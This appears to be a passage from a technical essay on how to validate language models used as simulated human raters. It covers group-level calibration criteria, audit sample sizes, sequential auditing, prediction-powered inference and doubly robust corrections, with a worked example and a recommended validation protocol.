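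The result applies to the hardest cases, where the list of groups can grow as the target error shrinks. If the list is fixed, its groups divide the population into at most 2^|G| cells, where |G| is the number of groups, and estimating the average ratings in all the cells takes about 2^|G|/ε² ratings. The running example is one of these easy cases. C contains only a table of the four cell averages, and 323 raters per cell are enough to estimate each average to within 0.05. This approach soon becomes impractical as the number of groups grows, since 20 overlapping groups could produce about a million cells.

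*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* considers classes of groups that are too large to list. An algorithm can explore such a class only through a search procedure that finds the best-fitting group for given weights. The paper's algorithm needs about d/ε³ ratings, where d is a standard measure of how rich the class is. Earlier methods of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷. An algorithm that can go through the whole class needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε².

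The same paper shows that computing the multicalibration error of a given predictor, as someone auditing another person's model would need to do, can be harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor. The audit needs a manageable number of ratings, about (d + m)/ε² for a predictor with m different values, but the computation is difficult. The predictor may be too high or too low at each value, and the auditor has to find the group with the largest total error over all the values. Trying every combination of directions takes 2^m searches, and under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can closely approximate the answer in all cases. Someone learning a predictor can avoid this problem by choosing predictions that are easy to control.

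This matters less in practice. An auditor with a short list of groups can compute each group's error directly. For a large class of groups, rounding the predictions to ten values reduces the work to 1,024 searches, although rounding can hide errors that cancel out. Swap multicalibration error, a stricter measure that allows a different group for each predicted value, takes only 2m searches but needs about md/ε² ratings.

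### Binned and cumulative errors

The number of ratings needed also depends on the calibration measure. The most common one, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the average rating in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of ratings in each.

The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 ratings and true rates near 0.3, chance alone produces an error of about 0.04 with ten equal bins and 0.08 with fifty. Wide bins are less noisy but can hide errors. Suppose a model predicts 0.31 for half of a group and 0.39 for the other half, and the true rates are 0.36 and 0.34. With one bin from 0.3 to 0.4, the average prediction and the average true rate are both 0.35, so the measured error is zero.

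Guy and colleagues recommend a cumulative measure, the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. It sorts the ratings by prediction, keeps a running total of the residuals, and divides the gap between the highest and lowest totals by the number of ratings. In the example with the hidden error, the total rises through the first half and falls back through the second, which gives 0.025. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 ratings, chance produces about 0.023, so this small error would still be hard to detect. The formula for this noise assumes that the ratings are independent.

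The cumulative measure is good for judging whether a group has any calibration problem. Gaps in a few wide bins are easier to interpret, because a reader can see, for example, that the model predicts 20% where 35% of people object. The researcher should fix the bins and groups before looking at the ratings, whichever measure they use.

### Audits that stop early

A researcher who checks the results after every rating and stops as soon as they look significant will eventually reject even a perfect model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows this kind of checking and also lets the researcher choose which group to sample next based on the results so far.

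The test works like a series of bets. Suppose a simulated rater must be right at least 60% of the time in every group. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the rater's accuracy in a group is 40%. Each wrong prediction multiplies the money by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the rater is right 60% of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks the total. Reaching 20 units counts as evidence of failure at the 5% level.

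F is right for only 30% of older northerners. The auditor reaches 20 units once wrong predictions outnumber correct ones by eight, which takes 20 ratings on average if each comes from a different person. This fits Zhou and colleagues' experiments, in which an auditor who already knew the bad group needed as few as 15 to 25 observations. (The standard has to allow for each group's disagreement floor.)

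They also tested a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to sample mostly from those with low agreement.

Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the simulations, auditors with weak search strategies often passed models that had a problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore have the auditor set a budget in advance, and prove that no valid test can do better than chance at certifying a pass before that budget runs out. A pass is evidence that no large group fails, but only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find such a group. The ratings also can't be used to estimate average error in the usual way, because the auditor deliberately looked for failures.

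Researchers can therefore use sequential audits to reject a bad simulated rater without collecting many human ratings, and to monitor a simulated rater after the chatbot or its users change. To approve a simulated rater, they should collect a planned sample.

### A validation protocol and its budget

In a reasonable protocol for the four cells in the example, the researcher could accept an average error of up to 0.10 in any cell.

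1. Before collecting ratings, write down the population, the groups, the tolerance and the error measures. Run the simulated rater on all the items and save its predictions.
2. Recruit 200 people in each cell. Each person rates five of 500 responses, assigned so that two people in every cell rate each response. This gives 1,000 ratings per cell.
3. Compute the average residual in each cell, with an interval that covers all four cells at once. If a person's residuals have a correlation of 0.2 and an item's 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.9. The margin is then 0.05. The actual correlations should replace these guesses once the data are in.
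4. Pass a cell if its whole interval lies within 0.10 of zero, fail it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise call the result undecided.
5. Compute each cell's Brier score and subtract the disagreement floor, estimated from the pairs of people who rated the same response. With 500 pairs per cell, the floor has a margin of about 0.02.
6. Check calibration in three wide bands of predictions within each cell.
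7. Search the ratings for other bad groups, such as older people judging medical answers. Confirm the most worrying one with 625 new ratings from 125 members of that group.

A perfect simulated rater has about a 95% chance of passing step 4 in all four cells. F would almost certainly fail in the two small cells, where it is off by 0.32, and its result would probably be undecided in the two large ones, where it is off by 0.08. The regions and age bands need no separate test for average error, because the gap in each region or age band is a weighted average of the gaps in its cells.

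Step 6 is less precise, with a margin of about 0.08 for each of the 12 combinations of cell and band. That is small enough to detect an error as large as O's 0.25, but too large to confirm that every error is below 0.10. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 10,000 ratings instead of 4,000.

| Stage | People | Ratings | Margin for the average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check of four cells | 800 | 4,000 | 0.05 in all four cells at once |
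| Confirming one suspected group | 125 | 625 | 0.05 in that group |
| Total | 925 | 4,625 | |

If the researcher uses these ratings to repair the simulated rater, the repaired version needs a new sample of 4,000 for its own test.

The whole protocol is practical for short texts, taking about 77 hours of people's time at one minute per rating. For work like the expert comparisons in GDPval, which took over an hour each, it would take more than 4,600 hours. A researcher who can't get that many hours of rating could test fewer groups or accept a wider margin. They could also keep some human ratings permanently and supplement them with the model's, as Kim (2026) suggests in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. The model rates every item and people rate a subsample, with more of the human ratings going to the kinds of item where the model predicts people's ratings poorly.

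## Should the two criteria replace average fit?

The argument for replacing average fit with worst-group error and multicalibration has four premises:

1. People use simulated raters where errors about particular groups do harm.
2. A simulated rater can have good average fit and still make large errors about some groups.
3. The two criteria detect such errors.
4. The tests are affordable.

The second premise is the safest. It follows from arithmetic, and comparisons with real raters have turned up examples, although Brown and colleagues found only small gaps. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) lists several more. In one, GPT-3 simulated American voters, and its answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94 overall but only about 0.02 among political independents.

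The other premises need more qualification. And even if all four hold, they might only support adding the two criteria to average fit.

### Uses that need only an average

Some people only want to know what share of a fixed population would call a response harmful, and F, which predicts 38% for everyone, works well for them.

Average fit can mislead these people too. O, which exaggerates the differences between cells, has an average prediction of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 23%, which is 15 points too low. But O predicts 70% of individual ratings correctly and F only 62%, so anyone who chose by accuracy would pick O. These people need an average residual of zero over the whole population, which is multiaccuracy with "everyone" as the only group.

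Most other uses depend on groups, including comparing groups, making decisions about individuals and training assistants. So the first premise holds for many uses but not all, and the right criterion depends on the use.

### Who chooses the groups

Both criteria cover only the groups on a list, and a developer who wants to pass can list only broad groups. But average fit also involves a choice of groups, since it treats all raters as one group. A written list at least lets outsiders object to missing groups or write their own list.

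A more serious objection is that demographic labels are weak predictors of how a person will rate something. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examines people's labels of tweets as sexist or not. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographics and everything else accounted for the remaining 8%.

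However, a trait can predict individuals weakly and still go with a large difference between groups. In the running example, region and age explain only 0.0256/0.2356, or 11%, of the variance in individual ratings, yet the cells differ by 40 percentage points. The tweet data show something similar. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist, so if 30% of White annotators would give a tweet that label, about 70% of Black annotators would. (The same analysis puts the odds for annotators from Africa at only 0.06 times those of the comparison group. Two such extreme estimates for overlapping groups suggest that neither is very stable.)

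*Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that rater attributes seem to matter most when they match the content, such as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic texts. A good list of groups should therefore include combinations of rater attributes and item content, not just demographic groups.

### Whether the tests are affordable

As the last section showed, the tests are practical for short texts but often not for expert work.

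Researchers can rule out some models before paying for any of this. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) asked models how men, women and the average person would rate the harm of various claims to specific groups. The average person's rating should lie between the other two. When they required this to hold for at least 80% of claims, only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt passed. A second check compared the simulated gender gaps with those expected from expert judgment or a small survey. None of the nine models passed both checks.

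These checks can reject a model but can't approve one. F would pass the first check easily, because it gives everyone the same rating.

### From adding to replacing

The strongest objection to dropping average fit is that a model can be calibrated without being informative. Another way of splitting the Brier score makes this precise. Let m(v) be the share of people who say "harmful" among cases with the prediction v, and let p be the overall share. Then

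Brier score = average of (f − m(f))² − variance of m(f) + p(1 − p).

The first term is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which is larger when the predictions separate cases with high and low rates of "harmful". The last term is the same for every model.

| Simulated rater | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.2356 |
| O | 0.0625 | 0.0256 | 0.2725 |
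| C | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.21 |

Multicalibration limits only the calibration error, within each group, which is why C could pass earlier and still be useless for choosing between responses.

Some measures of average fit have the same weakness. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes an evaluation of 43 language models on US census survey questions, where high alignment scores may simply have reflected how close the real answers were to a uniform distribution. Chen and colleagues also point out that studies of individual predictions usually lack a baseline that doesn't use a language model, so readers can't tell whether the model predicts better than a demographic lookup table.

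Worst-group excess error can detect a lack of discrimination, but it needs repeated ratings of the same items and describes only one group. Reporting discrimination for each group is simpler, for instance by measuring how often the model correctly predicts which of two responses more people in the group would call harmful.

Choosing a model by worst-group error instead of average error can mean choosing one that is slightly better in one group and far worse in another, as in Agarwal and Zhang's example.

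The best reply is to set a limit on worst-group error instead of ranking models by it. Evaluators can then use average fit to choose among models whose error is within the limit for every group.

### The case against "validate, then simulate"

A rival view is that no validation score can justify replacing human ratings with simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues criticize a common practice called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people on some tasks and then use it alone on related ones. They cite a study in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

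Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they give two conditions under which simulated answers can simply replace human ones:

- The model's training data must not include any of the questions to which the researcher wants to generalize. Otherwise, its performance on the tested questions may overstate its performance on the rest.
- Its errors must not change the averages that define the quantity of interest. When a researcher compares two groups, for example, the average error has to be the same in both.

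Hullman and colleagues think that the second condition is much harder to establish, and that a researcher confident of it would no longer need the simulation. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman adds that the same conditions apply when language models rate texts.

This is a very strong argument against average fit, which doesn't address the second condition at all, but it is weaker against the stricter criteria. A model that is multiaccurate on two groups has an average error of zero in both, so it meets the condition for comparing them, at least on the kind of items in the test. The test can't show that the same will hold for new questions.

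Hullman and colleagues also describe a partial solution. The researcher defines the full set of questions in advance and collects human answers to a random sample of them. Performance on the sample then gives a fair estimate of performance on the whole set, even if the model has memorized some of the questions.

### Prediction-powered inference

The alternative that Hullman and colleagues prefer is to keep collecting some human ratings and use them to correct the simulated ones. The best-known method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose n people have given ratings y, and the model has made predictions f for those people and for a much larger sample of N people from the same population. The estimate of the average rating is

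(average of f over the N people) + (average of y − f over the n people).

If the model is too low on average, the second term adds back the difference. For O, the estimate is on average 0.23 + 0.15 = 0.38, which is correct. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (y − f)/n + variance of f/N).

When N is very large, the method therefore gives a more precise estimate than the human ratings alone if y − f varies less than y does. In a later version, researchers multiply the predictions by a number λ, which they choose to make the variance as small as possible. If the model is useless, λ is about zero, so the predictions barely worsen the estimate.

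The table shows how many human ratings it would take to get the same precision without a model, if the researcher has 500 ratings and a very large N.

| Simulated rater | Average prediction | Equivalent ratings, λ = 1 | Equivalent ratings, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.38 | 500 | 500 |
| O | 0.23 | 471 | 561 |
| C | 0.38 | 561 | 561 |

F contributes nothing, although its average prediction is exactly right. O is as useful as C once λ shrinks its exaggerated predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that the variance with the best λ depends on the model only through its correlation with the human ratings. Correlation measures average fit. It cannot separate O from C, but that does no harm here, so average fit is the right way to choose a model for corrected estimates.

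The gains tend to be small. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance in the ratings, n ratings become equivalent to about n/(1 − R²) ratings. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large US surveys. Conventional statistical models added the equivalent of 7% to 12% more respondents, and language models added less. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. In the running example, a pollster who knows the sizes of the four cells could get the same 12% gain as C by reweighting the 500 ratings, without any model.

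Hullman expects larger gains for ratings of texts, because trained coders usually agree with each other more than survey respondents do.

### Corrections also need groups

A correction for the whole population can make the estimates for particular groups worse. Adding 0.15 to all of O's predictions fixes its overall average, but its predictions for older northerners, which were already 0.25 too high, become 0.40 too high. Tigre and Souto report a real case in which a population-level correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%.

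The solution is to correct each group with its own human ratings, which means choosing a list of groups and recruiting enough people from each. These are also the main difficulties with the stricter criteria, so the rival view doesn't avoid them. Emmenegger and colleagues warn that sharing one correction across groups causes bias when the model's errors differ between them. Their method instead uses other groups to learn how the model's scores relate to human ratings, then corrects the result with the target group's own ratings. They prove that, in large samples, this can improve on the best λ only if the relation is nonlinear.

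### When the human ratings come from the wrong people

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form assumes that the people who gave ratings are a random sample of the population of interest. Crowdworkers often aren't. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore combine two corrections. They ask a language model to rate each item as a person with given characteristics would, and call the result a persona rating. They then train a second model, m, to predict human ratings from the persona rating and the features of the rater and item. The estimate is

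(average of m over the target population) + (average of w × (y − m) over the human ratings).

The weight w is the share of that kind of rater and item in the target population divided by its share among the people asked. It also adjusts for people who drop out.

Suppose the human ratings come from the running example's original panel, where 20% of raters belong to the two cells with a 70% rate of "harmful". Half of the target population belongs to those cells, so the true average is 0.5. If m is as uninformative as F, its average is 0.38. The correct weights are 2.5 for the two small cells and 0.625 for the two large ones, which makes the second term 0.5 × 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.12 and the total 0.5. If m is as good as C, the total is 0.5 even when all the weights are wrongly set to 1. The estimate fails only if both m and the weights are wrong, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.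 In practice both are approximate, and the confidence intervals are valid if the product of their errors shrinks fast enough as the sample grows.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on data based on DICES and PRISM, in which they controlled how much the raters and items differed from the target. This table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average.

| Method | DICES | PRISM |
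|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 1% | 0% |
| A refined version of it | 40% | 66% |
| Doubly robust | 86% | 93% |

The advantage is large, but even the doubly robust intervals had less than 95% coverage. The experiments were also partly artificial, since the "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5 and the persona ratings in the main experiments were the target ratings with added errors.

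Tigre and Souto point out that the method assumes similar people would rate similar items the same way in both populations. They propose a related correction for survey nonresponse, which needs a complete list of the people invited. The correction fails if, among people with the same known traits, the decision to respond still depends on the answer they would have given. In their simulations of this case, the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. They recommend abandoning a simulated panel when there isn't enough support for either trusting it or correcting it.

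### Correction during training

All of these methods correct an average. They don't show which individual predictions are wrong, so they can't help a simulated rater that has to score each new response while an assistant is being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training on AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with a model's estimate of it. Any bias in the estimate can then carry over into what the assistant learns.

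There is an exception when developers train on a fixed collection of responses. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

corrected loss = (loss with AI labels) − (weighted average of the loss with AI labels minus the loss with human labels).

They compute the second term on responses that have both kinds of label, weighted to account for how the human-labeled responses differ from the rest. In their experiments on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, the results came close to training on human labels alone. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators.

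A second method by Xia and colleagues updates the weights as the assistant changes. This should work while the assistant still gives responses like those people have rated. But in the earlier example of an assistant that learned to apologize, apologies went from one in 1,000 responses to nearly all of them. Each human-rated apology would need a weight of almost 1,000, and a small sample would probably contain none. So developers who train against a simulated rater still need new human ratings as the responses change.

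### When both answers are reasonable

So far, we have assumed that each person has one correct rating for each item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this is often false. A person may think "harmful" and "not harmful" are both reasonable, depending on how one reads the instructions, but the form allows only one answer.

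Suppose 20% of a group think only "harmful" is reasonable, 50% think only "not harmful" is, and 30% accept both. The recorded share of "harmful" could then be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how the last 30% choose. If older people who accept both tend to pick "harmful" and younger people who accept both tend to pick "not harmful", the two age groups could seem to differ by up to 30 points even if their views are identical. A simulated rater would have to reproduce this difference to be multicalibrated.

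Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover raters' underlying views from single answers unless the instructions say how to choose when several seem right. Relying on single answers also changes which model looks best. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first of eight models when compared with human ratings that allowed several answers, but second from last on the usual single-answer test. Over 11 tasks and nine models, models chosen with the usual test performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with multiple-answer ratings.

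The objection applies equally to average fit. It is a reason to change the question people are asked rather than to abandon tests on groups. If people mark every answer they find reasonable, "accepts the label harmful" becomes a yes-or-no outcome, and both criteria apply to it unchanged. Each user can then decide how to handle the doubtful cases. A children's app, for example, might hide them.

### The alternative annotator test

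Calderon and colleagues' test, which leaves out one annotator at a time, uses a different standard, under which a model is good enough if using it works at least as well as hiring another person. For each annotator, they count how often the model agrees with the others at least as well as that annotator does, and how often the reverse is true. The model wins if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

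This is a sensible standard when a project needs one label per item and would otherwise hire another annotator. But F could pass it. If three raters drawn at random from the example's population judge each response, F does at least as well as the omitted rater about 95% of the time, and the omitted rater does at least as well as F about 85% of the time. (Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for data in which one label dominates.)

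The test also needs enough ratings from each person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found the share of wins uninformative in a study where 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each. Omar and colleagues' version avoids this problem because it doesn't track individual annotators, but they recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2. For projects that need to represent different groups, they propose running the test separately within each group, which again requires choosing the groups and collecting ratings from all of them.

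### Matching the criterion to the use

This table gives the best-supported choice for each kind of use.

| Use | Criterion or method |
|---|---|
| Average rating in one population | Prediction-powered inference, with the model chosen by correlation |
| Average ratings in several groups | The same, with a separate correction in each group |
| Average rating in a population that differs from the people asked | Doubly robust estimation |
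| One label per item, in place of another annotator | Alternative annotator test, within each group if groups matter |
| Decisions about individuals | Multicalibration, plus discrimination in each group |
| Ratings for a panel of unknown makeup | A limit on worst-group excess error, then average fit |
| Training an assistant | A limit on ranking errors in every group, checked again on new responses |
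| Choosing which human study to run | Cheap consistency checks, since the study itself will test the idea |

The first three uses require some human ratings for the questions of interest. Without them, multiaccuracy on similar questions is better evidence than average fit, but the estimate depends on the model making the same errors on both sets of questions.

The table's recommendation for training is to limit ranking errors rather than calibration errors, because an equal error on every response does not harm training. This recommendation is based mostly on theory.
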